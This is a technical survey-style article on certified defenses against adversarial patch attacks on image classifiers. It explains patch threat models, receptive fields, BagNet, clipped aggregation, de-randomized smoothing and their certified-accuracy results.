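# Certified defenses against adversarial patches that aggregate features from small image regions

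## Up to 2019: patch attacks, receptive fields and BagNet

An image classifier, now nearly always a neural network, assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a small contiguous area of the picture that an attacker can change in any way to make the classifier return a wrong label. The attacker can print the patch as a sticker and put it on or near an object, so that it appears in the pictures a camera sends to the classifier. A certified defense is a classifier with a procedure that can prove, for a given image, that no patch up to a stated size will change the label.

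One family of certified defenses uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small region of the image. A patch can then affect only a limited number of features, and the defender can calculate that limit in advance. The defense combines the features so that corrupting that many of them cannot change the prediction. Networks with such small regions came from separate work on making classifiers easier to interpret.

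### The attack

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the patch attack in *Adversarial Patch*. Most earlier adversarial examples changed each pixel too little for a person to notice, and the attacker usually had to compute a new change for every picture. Brown's group instead pastes a visible patch onto random training images at random positions, scales and rotations, and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent to raise the average log-probability of a class that the attacker has picked. Because the average covers many images and placements, the finished patch also works in scenes that were not used to train it.

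In their demonstration, VGG16, a standard classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet photo classes, labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far less well. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to how the classification task is set up. A photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to detect the most salient item, and a patch can be more salient than any real object.

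Related attacks followed quickly. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defenses, lists LaVAN (Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise), which works on digital images, and PatchAttack, which uses reinforcement learning to find patches without access to the inside of the network.

### What the attacker may do

A proof needs an exact statement of what it covers. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give the version that most of this literature uses. The attacker chooses one contiguous region of the image, anywhere, including on top of the object that the classifier should recognise. Inside the region the attacker may set every pixel to any valid value, and outside it the image stays as it was. The defender knows an upper bound on the size of the region and nothing about its position. In symbols, with x the original image, p a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere,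 and x″ the attacker's content, the attacked image is

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker wins if x′ receives any wrong label. This untargeted goal is easier to reach than one particular wrong label, and so harder to defend against. The attacker also has full knowledge of the network, its weights and the defense, which security researchers call the white-box setting.

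The region is usually a square. A proof for a square also covers every shape that fits inside it, because an attacker who may repaint the whole square may also repaint any part of it. This threat model excludes two separate stickers at opposite ends of the image. For ImageNet pictures, the square typically covers 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 3% is a square of about 39 by 39.

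### Surviving known attacks and holding a proof

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly. Comparing it with the undefended model's accuracy on the same images shows how much the defense lowers accuracy.

Accuracy under attack is harder to measure. The ideal measure is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that computing this share exactly is intractable in general, so researchers estimate bounds on it. They get an upper bound by running the best attack they have and counting the images the model still classifies correctly, since a better attack may cause more errors. They get a lower bound by counting only the images for which they can prove that no patch causes an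 error, since an image without a proof may still be safe.

Certified accuracy, the lower bound, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof covers every allowed patch. Xiang's group calls it provable robust accuracy. It always refers to a patch size and falls as that size grows. Chiang and colleagues tested one of their defended networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Under a standard attack with a 5-by-5-pixel patch, the network classified 29.1% of a sample of 400 images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 24.9%. Apart from sampling error, its true accuracy against such patches lies between these two figures. A stronger attack could lower the first figure but not the second.

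### From feature map to label

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across the previous layer's output and computes a weighted sum at each position. The last convolutional layer outputs the final feature map, a grid with a list of numbers at each position. Each list is a local feature.

The usual network then averages the local features over all positions and multiplies the resulting list by a matrix of weights to get a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score.

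The two last steps can change places. Let u₁ to uₙ be the local features, W the matrix of class weights and b a constant for each class. Then

W · (1/n)(u₁ + … + uₙ) + b = (1/n)[(W·u₁ + b) + … + (W·uₙ + b)]

because averaging and multiplying by a matrix are both linear. A tiny case makes this concrete. Suppose there are two positions with features (2, 0) and (0, 4), class A adds the two numbers, and class B doubles the first. Averaging first gives (1, 2), so A scores 3 and B scores 2. Scoring first gives A the values 2 and 4 and B the values 4 and 0, and the averages are again 3 and 2.

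The network's output is the same either way, but scoring first gives each position its own class scores, called local logits, and the final score is their plain average. The class with the highest local logit at a position is that position's local prediction. Xiang and colleagues call the local scores for one class, over all positions, the class evidence for that class. A defender can then ask which positions a patch can alter and how much those positions can add to a wrong class's score.

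### Receptive fields

A patch can alter a local feature only if it overlaps the feature's receptive field, the set of input pixels that can influence that feature. The size of the receptive field depends largely on the network's kernel sizes. For example, a layer with kernel size 3 turns a row of five input cells into three cells, each computed from three neighbouring inputs. A second such layer turns those three cells into one output that depends on all five inputs. If either kernel had size 1 instead, each output would depend on only three inputs.

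*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for the width of the receptive field in a network with a single path from input to output. The width is 1 plus a contribution from each layer. A layer with kernel size k contributes k − 1 times the product of the strides of all earlier layers, where the stride is the number of cells the kernel moves at each step. Two layers of kernel size 3 and stride 1 have a field of width 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If the first layer has stride 2 instead, the width is 1 + 2 + 2·2 = 7. A kernel of size 1 adds nothing. For images, the formula applies separately to height and width.

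In deep networks these sums become large. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) list ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, with a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels and an overall stride of 32 in *receptive field*, the code library that accompanies their article. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the network produces a 7 by 7 grid of local features. Even the receptive field of a corner feature extends past the opposite edges of the image, so each of the 49 features can depend on every pixel.

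Designers choose large receptive fields because they help networks recognise objects. AI Summer, a tutorial site, quotes a finding by Araujo's group that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the receptive field size, so the returns diminish as the field grows. A defense that shrinks the field gives up some accuracy.

The formula describes which pixels can influence the output, but some influence it more than others. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that the influence follows a Gaussian, bell-shaped distribution and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. The five-cell example suggests why. The middle cell reaches the output through three paths, the cells beside it through two each, and the outermost cells through one each, and more layers widen the difference. A proof still cannot ignore the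 pixels with weak influence, because the attacker can choose the values that best exploit that influence.

### Why a small patch defeats an ordinary network

Xiang and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels to find out how such a small change could have such a large effect. They used 5,000 random ImageNet validation images and the full validation sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each image, they tried five random patch positions, optimised the patch for 500 steps at each, and kept the best result. Then they scored each position of the feature map separately.

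| Wrong predictions of ResNet-50, patch of 3% of pixels | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local predictions, clean images | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Local predictions, attacked images | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Final predictions, attacked images | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

On ImageNet, the patch raised the share of wrong local predictions by 24.5 percentage points, about eight times the share of the image it covered. On the two smaller datasets, the rise was about 40 points. The rises were this large because the network's large receptive field lets a patch in one spot affect features all over the grid. The patch did not make every local prediction wrong, which fits the uneven influence that Luo's group measured.

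Wrong local predictions explain only part of the failure. On attacked ImageNette images, 99.1% of the final predictions were wrong, even though 43.6% of the local predictions were still correct and the errors could be split among nine other classes. The other cause was the size of the scores. When Xiang's group plotted the class evidence in attacked images, the class that the attack favoured had extremely large local scores, well above those of the true class.

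Averaging does not protect against an extreme score at one position. Suppose each of 49 positions scores "dog" at 10 and "toaster" at 0. An attacker who controls one position changes its scores to 0 for "dog" and 600 for "toaster". The average is now 480/49, or about 9.8, for "dog" and 600/49, or about 12.2, for "toaster". The network therefore outputs "toaster", even though the other 48 positions still score "dog" higher.

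The study suggests two design changes. Smaller receptive fields reduce the number of features that a patch can reach. Secure aggregation replaces the average with a rule that bounds how far a limited number of corrupted features can shift the result. Both changes are needed. If receptive fields are large, a patch may corrupt every feature, and then no aggregation rule helps. Plain averaging remains vulnerable even with small fields, because one extreme score can still decide the outcome.

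### BagNet

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) had already introduced a network with small receptive fields, built to make the decisions of neural networks easier to explain. In an ordinary deep network, the effect of any part of the image depends on many other parts, so it is hard to tell what a decision is based on. Before deep learning, the leading classifiers were bag-of-features models, which counted how often each element from a vocabulary of small visual elements occurred in the picture and ignored its location. With a linear classifier on top of these counts, one could calculate exactly how much each element contributed to the decision.

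BagNet builds that structure into a modern network, ResNet-50, by replacing many of its 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels and changing a few strides. By the receptive field formula, a 1 by 1 kernel adds nothing, so the last layer's field stays small. The network computes a list of 2,048 numbers from each small square of the image, a linear classifier turns each list into class scores, and averaging those scores over all squares gives the final scores. This is the score-first route described above, and Brendel and Bethge also rely on being able to swap the order of averaging and scoring. The local scores for a class form a heatmap of how strongly each part of the image supports that class.

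BagNet has three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, with receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels on a side. A square of 17 by 17 pixels is about 0.6% of a 224 by 224 image. Even so, BagNet-17 reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% on ImageNet, meaning that the right label was among its five highest scores for 80.5% of images. This is roughly the level of AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning era in image recognition in 2012. BagNet-33 reached close to 87.6%, while the best bag-of-features models from before deep learning had reached up to 75%. The small fields also make BagNets slower, because the layers shrink the image less. They processed about 155 images per second, against 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

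The heatmaps helped explain how so little context could suffice. The network recognised book jackets mainly by the text on the cover and therefore confused them with T-shirts that carried text. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to photograph themselves holding one. ImageNet contains many such local cues, and ordinary networks appear to use them too. VGG-16 classified 79.4% of images correctly after a texture algorithm had scrambled them to remove their overall shapes, compared with 90.1% of the originals. Brendel and Bethge warned that a network that has learned textures will fail on cartoon-like pictures, which lack them. The same result is encouraging for defenders, within limits, because it means that small regions carry enough information to classify ordinary photographs fairly well.

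Two further findings in the paper matter for defense, although its authors did not pursue them in that direction.

The first is exact additivity. If someone alters several parts of an image that lie more than one field width apart, the total change in a BagNet's class score equals the sum of the changes that each alteration causes alone. A patch can change the local logits only at positions whose fields it overlaps, whereas in ResNet-50 it can change them at any position.

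The second concerns the size of the scores. The researchers replaced every local score of BagNet-33 with 0 if it lay below a threshold and 1 if it lay above. For certain thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the normal network's. Most of the useful information therefore lies in where the evidence for a class appears rather than in how strong it is. A defender can hope to lose little accuracy by capping the local scores so that no position can contribute an extreme value.

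BagNet as published takes a plain average of the scores from all positions without capping them. A patch can reach only some positions, but the scores there can outweigh all the rest, as in the example of the dog and the toaster. Xiang and colleagues therefore state that BagNet has no provable robustness on its own and serves only as a building block. Researchers began to pair small receptive fields with secure aggregation in 2020.

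### Heuristic defenses and how they fell

Other researchers had tried to find the patch and remove it before classification. Chiang and colleagues tested the two published methods of this kind. Digital Watermarking, which Hayes proposed in 2018, computes how strongly each pixel affects the network's loss and blanks out unusually dense clusters of high values. Local Gradient Smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues proposed in 2019, dampens the image wherever neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do inside a patch.

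The papers on Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking had both reported good results against attackers who ignored the defense. Chiang's group largely reproduced those results, then repeated the attack with the defense included in the optimisation. For Local Gradient Smoothing, they computed gradients directly through the smoothing step. Digital Watermarking contains an operation without a usable gradient, so when computing gradients they treated that operation as if it left the image unchanged.

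| Accuracy on ImageNet under attack | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing, attacker ignores it | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing, attacker includes it | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking, attacker ignores it | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking, attacker includes it | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The collapse is more striking because these attackers could place the patch only in the corners of the image. In one CIFAR-10 test, Digital Watermarking was less accurate on clean images (45.3%) than under the naive attack (59.3%). The method always removes something, so when there is no patch it deletes part of the real picture.

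### The first certificate

The failure of both methods led Chiang and colleagues to build the first certified defense against patches. It adapts interval bound propagation, which other researchers had developed for attacks that change every pixel slightly, to bound the values that every unit of the network can take. It does not use small receptive fields.

Fix one position for the patch. Each pixel inside it can then take any value from 0 to 1, and each pixel outside keeps its known value. The verifier carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. Write a range as its midpoint c and its half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

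c′ = W·c + b  and  r′ = |W|·r

where |W| contains the weights without their signs. For example, take a unit that computes 2a − d + 0.5e, where a and d are pixels inside the patch and e is a pixel outside it with value 0.8. The midpoint is 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the half-width is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the unit's value lies between −0.6 and 2.4. If the next step sets negative values to zero, as many networks do, the range becomes 0 to 2.4.

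At the end, every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the true class is at least as high as the highest score of every other class, no content at that position can change the prediction. The verifier repeats the calculation for every position and certifies the image only if this condition holds at all of them.

The ranges are safe but loose, because each step treats the values as independent. If two units copy the same pixel and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1. Such errors can build up over the layers. Chiang's group therefore trained the networks on the worst-case margins, so that the learned weights kept the ranges narrow.

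On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digit images, this worked well for tiny patches, with 98.5% clean accuracy and 91.6% certified accuracy against a 2 by 2 pixel patch. Certified accuracy fell to 62.0% for a 5 by 5 patch. CIFAR-10 was much harder, and the best large network had 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy against a 5 by 5 patch, which covers about 2.5% of the image. A model that misclassifies more than half of unpatched images in a ten-class task is of little practical use, so the result mattered mainly as proof that certification was possible.

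Computation was the other obstacle. A square patch with side n can occupy (m − n + 1)² positions in a square image with side m, which is 784 positions for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image. Each position needs its own pass through the network. The researchers estimated that training their largest network on all positions would take almost 15 days. They therefore trained on a sample of positions, either random or chosen by a second network that predicted the most dangerous ones, and checked every position only at the final evaluation. With small networks and a patch of 2 by 2 pixels on CIFAR-10, training on ten random positions instead of all of them cut the average training time from 56.4 hours to 0.8 and lowered certified accuracy from 39.9% to 35.6%.

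A 39 by 39 pixel patch can occupy 34,596 positions in a 224 by 224 image, and ImageNet needs much larger networks than CIFAR-10. Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet in its existing form. When Xiang and colleagues compared certified defenses, they could run it only on CIFAR-10 and marked it as computationally infeasible for the higher-resolution images. The networks that Chiang and colleagues certified ended in fully connected layers, through which every pixel can affect every class score, so the verifier had to trace the patch's effect through the whole network separately for each position.

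## Early 2020: the first counting certificates, from clipped scores and from votes

Small receptive fields allow a shorter proof than interval bounds do. The defender works out which local features a patch can overlap, assumes the attacker fully controls them all, and checks whether the remaining features are enough to determine the label.

Two groups published defenses on this principle in the first half of 2020. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, show a classifier one strip or block of the image at a time and count its votes. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, limit the size of BagNet's local scores. Levine and Feizi describe Clipped BagNet as concurrent work, similar to the block version of their own method.

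### How many features a patch can touch

Consider a single row of pixels first. In a network with receptive fields of width r and an overall stride of s, the fields begin at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on. A patch of width p that begins at pixel a ends at pixel a + p − 1, and a field that begins at pixel b ends at b + r − 1. They overlap if the field begins no later than the patch ends and ends no earlier than the patch begins, which means

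a − r + 1 ≤ b ≤ a + p − 1

This range contains p + r − 1 consecutive pixels. A field begins only at every s-th pixel, so the number of fields that begin inside the range is at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Xiang and colleagues derive the same formula by finding the widest patch that can overlap no more than n fields, which is n·s − r + 1 pixels wide. In a square image with square fields, the count applies to height and width alike. A square patch can therefore touch at most k = w² local features, and they lie together in a w by w window of the feature map.

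A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. BagNet-17 has a receptive field of r = 17 pixels and a stride of s = 8, so w = (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 and k = 6² = 36. The attacker therefore controls 36 of the 676 positions in the 26 by 26 feature map, or 5.3%.

The other BagNets also have a stride of 8. Their maps have ⌊(224 − r)/8⌋ + 1 positions per side, the number of fields that fit along one side of the image. This formula also gives the 26 positions of BagNet-17. For ResNet-50, which has a field of 483 pixels and a stride of 32, the window formula gives 17 positions per side, but the map has only 7, so the patch can reach every position.

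| Network | Receptive field | Window for a 32-pixel patch | Affected features (k) | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 | 5×5 | 25 of 729 | 3.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 | 6×6 | 36 of 676 | 5.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 | 8×8 | 64 of 576 | 11.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 483×483 | whole map | 49 of 49 | 100% |

Even BagNet-9 loses a larger share of its features than the patch covers of the image, because a feature counts as affected if the patch overlaps even one pixel of its receptive field. The rounding also makes k increase in steps. With BagNet-17, every patch from 25 to 32 pixels wide has a 6 by 6 window, so k = 36, while a 33-pixel patch has a 7 by 7 window, so k = 49. The 39-pixel patch that covers 3% of an ImageNet image also has k = 49.

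### The counting certificate

The proof also needs a limit on what each feature can contribute. Suppose that every local score lies between L and U, and that the classifier adds up each class's scores over all positions. Let A be the predicted class and B any other class. At each position, A's score minus B's lies between −(U − L) and U − L, and these differences add up to A's lead over B.

Now put a patch anywhere on the image. Positions outside its window keep their scores, because none of the pixels they depend on have changed. Inside the window, the worst the attacker can do is to give A the lowest score and B the highest, which makes each difference −(U − L). There are at most k such positions, so the lead after the attack is at least

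(lead over the untouched positions) − k(U − L)

If A's lead over B across the untouched positions exceeds k(U − L), a patch at that place cannot make B overtake A. The defender has to repeat this window test for every window and every rival class.

A simpler version needs only the lead over the whole map. Before the attack, the k positions in the window contributed at most k(U − L) to A's lead. The lead over the untouched positions is therefore at least the full lead minus k(U − L), and the window test is sure to succeed if

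full lead > 2k(U − L)

Call this the total test. It covers all patch positions at once, since nothing in it depends on where the window lies.

In a voting scheme, each position gives a class either 0 or 1, so U − L = 1 and a lead of more than 2k votes is enough. The threshold is 2k rather than k because one corrupted position can both take a vote from A and give one to B. With k = 36, a lead of more than 72 votes out of 676 proves that the prediction is stable. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) proves both tests valid for scores of 0 and 1, including when a position votes for several classes or for none.

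Suppose 380 positions vote for "dog" and 296 for "toaster". The total test certifies the image because the lead is 84, and even if the attacker turns 36 dog votes into toaster votes, dog still wins 344 to 332. If the votes are 370 to 306, the lead is only 64, and an attacker who finds a window with 36 dog votes can make toaster win 342 to 334.

But the second image may have no such window. If each of its windows contains at most 20 dog votes, the attacker can only narrow the vote to 350 to 326, and "dog" still wins. The total test still doesn't certify the image because it ignores where the votes lie. Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert addressed this weakness in 2021.

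Both tests require little computation. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels can occupy 37,249 positions in a 224 by 224 image, but a 26 by 26 feature map contains only 441 windows of 6 by 6. The network processes the image once, and the remaining work is addition. A patch near the border may affect fewer than 36 features, but they all lie inside one of these windows, so the proof covers that case too.

### Clipped BagNet

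BagNet keeps k small but does not usefully limit the scores. The scores are bounded because the weights are fixed and pixels lie between 0 and 1, but any bound derived from the weights alone is likely to be far above the lead of an ordinary image, so neither test would ever succeed.

Zhang's group therefore passes every local logit u through a function with a bounded output before adding up the scores. Xiang and colleagues give the function as

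clip(u) = tanh(0.05·u − 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve with values between −1 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes −0.76, a logit of 20 becomes 0, and a logit of 40 becomes 0.76. The curve then flattens, so 60 becomes 0.96 and 600 becomes practically 1. Clipping therefore preserves the order of the scores at a position, but an extreme score counts for little more than a high one.

In the earlier example, 49 positions each score "dog" at 10 and "toaster" at 0, and with plain averaging, one corrupted position with a toaster score of 600 changed the label. Clipping turns a score of 10 into −0.46 and a score of 0 into −0.76, so each untouched position adds 0.30 to the lead of "dog" over "toaster". The corrupted position now subtracts only 1.76 from that lead, while the other 48 positions add a total of 14.4, so the label stays "dog".

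The certificate is the window test. Clipped scores have a range of U − L = 2, so with k corrupted positions, A's total lead over its strongest rival at the untouched positions must exceed 2k. Checking that rival is enough, because A leads every other class by more. In the example, the image passes with up to six corrupted positions. It fails with seven, because A's total lead at the remaining 42 is 12.6 and the test requires more than 14.

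Voting schemes also use a threshold of 2k, but for a different reason. In Clipped BagNet, the defender removes the window's contribution and compares the remaining lead with 2k, where 2 is the width of the range from −1 to 1. In the voting test, the defender compares 2k with the full lead, including the votes that the attacker may change. The factor is 2 because each of those votes can move from A to B, which reduces the lead by 2. The following table gives both tests for both kinds of score, with the values for k = 36 in brackets.

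| Scores | Range of one score | Lead needed over untouched positions | Lead needed over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, 0 or 1 | 1 | more than k (36) | more than 2k (72) |
| Clipped with tanh, −1 to 1 | 2 | more than 2k (72) | more than 4k (144) |

If the defender halves the clipped scores and adds one half, they run from 0 to 1 like votes. This halves the leads, so the Clipped BagNet test now requires a lead of more than k across the untouched positions, the same as for votes.

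For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, a lead of 72 across 640 untouched positions is an average lead of 0.11 per position. This seems modest for a single position, since a logit of 5 for the right class and 0 for the rival gives a lead of 0.13 after clipping. Reaching it on average is harder because many small squares of an image contain no sign of the right class, and some point to a wrong one.

Xiang's group clipped the logits at fixed limits on unattacked ImageNette images to measure how much networks depend on a few high local scores.

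| Clean accuracy on ImageNette | No limits | Logits cut to 0–50 | Logits cut to 0–15 | Logits cut to 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 97.2% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 94.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 95.9% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| BagNet-9 | 92.5% | 91.4% | 85.4% | 73.8% |

A tight limit reduces accuracy more when the receptive field is smaller. Xiang and colleagues explain that a network with small fields makes few correct local predictions, and these need large logits to outweigh the rest. On CIFAR-10, whose tiny images put even less detail in each square, the tightest limit reduced BagNet-17's accuracy from 85.4% to 64.5%. Brendel and Bethge had reported a drop of only 3 to 4% with scores of 0 or 1, but they used BagNet-33 and measured top-5 accuracy.

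The choice of clipping function is therefore a compromise. A tight limit lowers clean accuracy because it discards evidence that the network relies on. A loose limit such as tanh(0.05·u − 1), which flattens only at logits around 60, keeps more of that evidence. But ordinary positions then score well below the limit, while the proof must cover an attacker who can use the full range at all k positions.

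Metzen and Yatsura add that Clipped BagNet applies clipping to a network trained without it, so training does not increase the lead that the certificate depends on, and the clipping settings need careful tuning. Clipping was still convenient to reuse, and *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defense for systems that locate objects in pictures, also combines BagNet with clipped features.

### De-randomized smoothing

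Levine and Feizi arrived at the same kind of certificate from randomized smoothing, a family of defenses that classify many noisy copies of an image and return the most common answer. They had earlier built such a defense against sparse attacks, which change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. Its noise is ablation, meaning that each copy shows a few randomly chosen pixels and hides the rest. If the attacker has changed only a few pixels, most copies show none of the changed ones.

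The older defense also applies to patches, which are a kind of sparse attack, but it works poorly against them. If each copy of a 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 image shows 25 random pixels, about 46% of copies include at least one pixel from a 5 by 5 patch. To certify the image, the defense needs one class to win more than 50% plus 46%, or about 96%, of all copies. Levine and Feizi could certify 13.3% of images with this setting. With 50 visible pixels, about 72% of copies include part of the patch, so the required share exceeds 100% and certified accuracy is zero.

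They therefore chose adjacent visible pixels, which tend to fall inside or outside the patch together. In an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four random pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, but a 2 by 2 block does so only 25%. The gain is larger in real images. A strip four pixels wide and the full height of a CIFAR-10 image contains 128 pixels, yet it overlaps a 5 by 5 patch at only 8 of the strip's 32 possible positions.

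The defense has two forms. Block smoothing shows a square block, and band smoothing shows a full-height column or a full-width row. A single neural network, the base classifier, labels every ablated copy of the image:

1. For each possible position of the strip or block, the defense replaces all other pixels with a special "null" value. Extra colour channels make this value distinct from every real colour, including black.
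2. The base classifier assigns the copy a score for each class, and these scores add up to 1. Every class whose score reaches a threshold θ gets a vote. If none does, the classifier abstains.
3. The defense adds up the votes over all positions and returns the class with the most. In a tie, the class that comes first in the list wins.

Levine and Feizi train the network on ablated images, choosing one random strip or block position for each batch, so it learns to label an image from a single part.

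Each vote is a local feature whose receptive field is the visible part of the image. BagNet gets small receptive fields from small kernels, whereas ablation imposes them on any network by hiding the other pixels. The base classifier's own receptive field may cover the whole image, because hidden pixels have no effect on the vote. Ablation requires a separate pass through the network for each position, while BagNet handles all positions in one pass.

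The count of affected votes follows from the earlier formula with a stride of 1, because the visible region moves one pixel at a time. Let r be the width of the strip or block and p the width of the patch. A strip has to overlap the patch along one axis only, a block along both. This gives

k = p + r − 1 for strips, and k = (p + r − 1)² for blocks

Columns and blocks that run over the edge of the image continue on the opposite side, so a patch at the border touches as many of them as a patch elsewhere. An image of width w and height h therefore has w columns or w·h blocks. Levine and Feizi then apply the total test for votes, but also accept a lead of exactly 2k if the predicted class would win a tie against the rival. For 5 by 5 patches and columns four pixels wide on CIFAR-10, k is 8, so a lead of more than 16 of the 32 votes is always enough.

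### Why the certificate is exact

Ordinary randomized smoothing has too many possible noisy copies to classify them all, so the defender estimates each class's share of the votes from a sample. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated confidence, 95% in Levine and Feizi's experiments. On MNIST, for example, the older defense worked best with 45 of 784 pixels visible, and there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 columns or 1,024 blocks, so the derandomized defense classifies them all. Its vote counts have no estimation error, and its guarantee is deterministic. The "(De)" in the paper's title refers to this removal of random sampling.

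Exact counts also allow a less demanding test. The sampling method that Levine and Feizi compare against estimates only the leading class's share of the votes and treats the rest as belonging to one rival. If the patch can affect a quarter of 32 votes, the leading class needs more than three quarters under that method, or at least 25. With exact counts, 20 votes are enough if the other 12 divide evenly among four classes, because the leading class is then 17 votes ahead and the patch can reduce that lead by at most 16.

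To isolate the effect of removing the randomness, Levine and Feizi compared sampled and complete counts of columns, each at its best width. With one vote per column and no abstentions, complete counting raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.3% to 22.2% on MNIST. Allowing the classifier to abstain or vote for several classes then raised certified accuracy to 53.2% on MNIST, but only to 58.1% on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi suggest that this option helps more on MNIST because many columns of its images are entirely black and a forced vote there usually goes to a wrong class, whereas a strip of a photograph always contains some information.

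### Results in 2020

On the CIFAR-10 test set, de-randomized smoothing with columns reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches, compared with 47.8% and 30.3% for the interval method of Chiang and colleagues. Training took about 2.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 15.4 hours for the interval method. On MNIST, the interval method had higher certified accuracy, about 60% compared with 52.4%, but lower clean accuracy.

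The column width controls a trade-off. Levine and Feizi tested widths from 1 to 11 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, and four of these widths show the trade-off at θ = 0.3.

| Column width | Affected votes (k) of 32 | Lead that always suffices | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | more than 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | more than 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | more than 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
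| 11 | 15 | more than 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Wider columns show more of the object, so clean accuracy keeps rising. But each extra pixel of width lets the patch affect one more vote, which raises the required lead by two. At width 11 the vote has to be almost unanimous, yet 45.1% of images still pass. A user who cares more about unpatched images could reasonably choose a width of 8, which gains 6.7 points of clean accuracy but loses 5.2 points of certified accuracy.

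Blocks did slightly worse than columns. A patch can affect 256 of the 1,024 votes from 12 by 12 blocks, the same one-quarter share as with columns of width 4. Each block shows 144 pixels and each column 128. Certified accuracy with these blocks was 55.7% on the same validation images. The gap was wider on MNIST, where the best blocks reached 44.0% and the best columns 53.2%. Rows reached only 45.3%, so the direction of the strip matters too, at least for digits. Showing two separate columns instead of one lowered certified accuracy on MNIST to 39.2%.

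Columns also need far fewer passes through the network than blocks. In Levine and Feizi's tests, evaluating 5,000 CIFAR-10 images took 31 seconds with columns and 851 with blocks. Slides on BagCert by Bosch (2021) report a similar ratio for 10,000 images, with 28 seconds for columns and 788 for blocks. A 299 by 299 pixel ImageNet image would need 89,401 passes with blocks, and Levine and Feizi tested only columns on ImageNet.

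Their ImageNet model used columns 25 pixels wide against patches of 42 by 42 pixels. A patch could then affect 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of the 299 votes, so a certificate could require a lead of more than 132 votes. On 1,000 test images, clean accuracy was 44.6% and certified accuracy was 13.9%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way for the certified figure.

That is low, but it was the first certified result against patches at this scale. Levine and Feizi compare it with the 14% that Local Gradient Smoothing, a heuristic defense, reached when Chiang's group attacked it with patches of the same size. The two figures are nearly equal, but only the certified one is a guarantee. The heuristic defense had higher clean accuracy, at 71%.

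The researchers also attacked their own CIFAR-10 model. Because a vote changes abruptly from 0 to 1, it has no useful gradient, so they optimised the patch against the underlying scores. On 500 test images, with 80 random starts of 150 steps each, accuracy stayed above the certified level, as the proof requires, and well above an undefended network's accuracy. In another test, which the certificate does not cover, they changed every pixel slightly, and the defended model did somewhat worse than the undefended one.

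The certificate does not depend on the patch's position, because k is the same everywhere, but it does depend on the size and number of patches. Two patches can affect up to 2k votes and so require a lead above 4k. For columns of width 4 and two 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the lead would have to exceed 32, but there are only 32 votes, so no image can be certified. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) uses the same ablation step for several patches, but adds a filter in front of it and tests the result with attacks.

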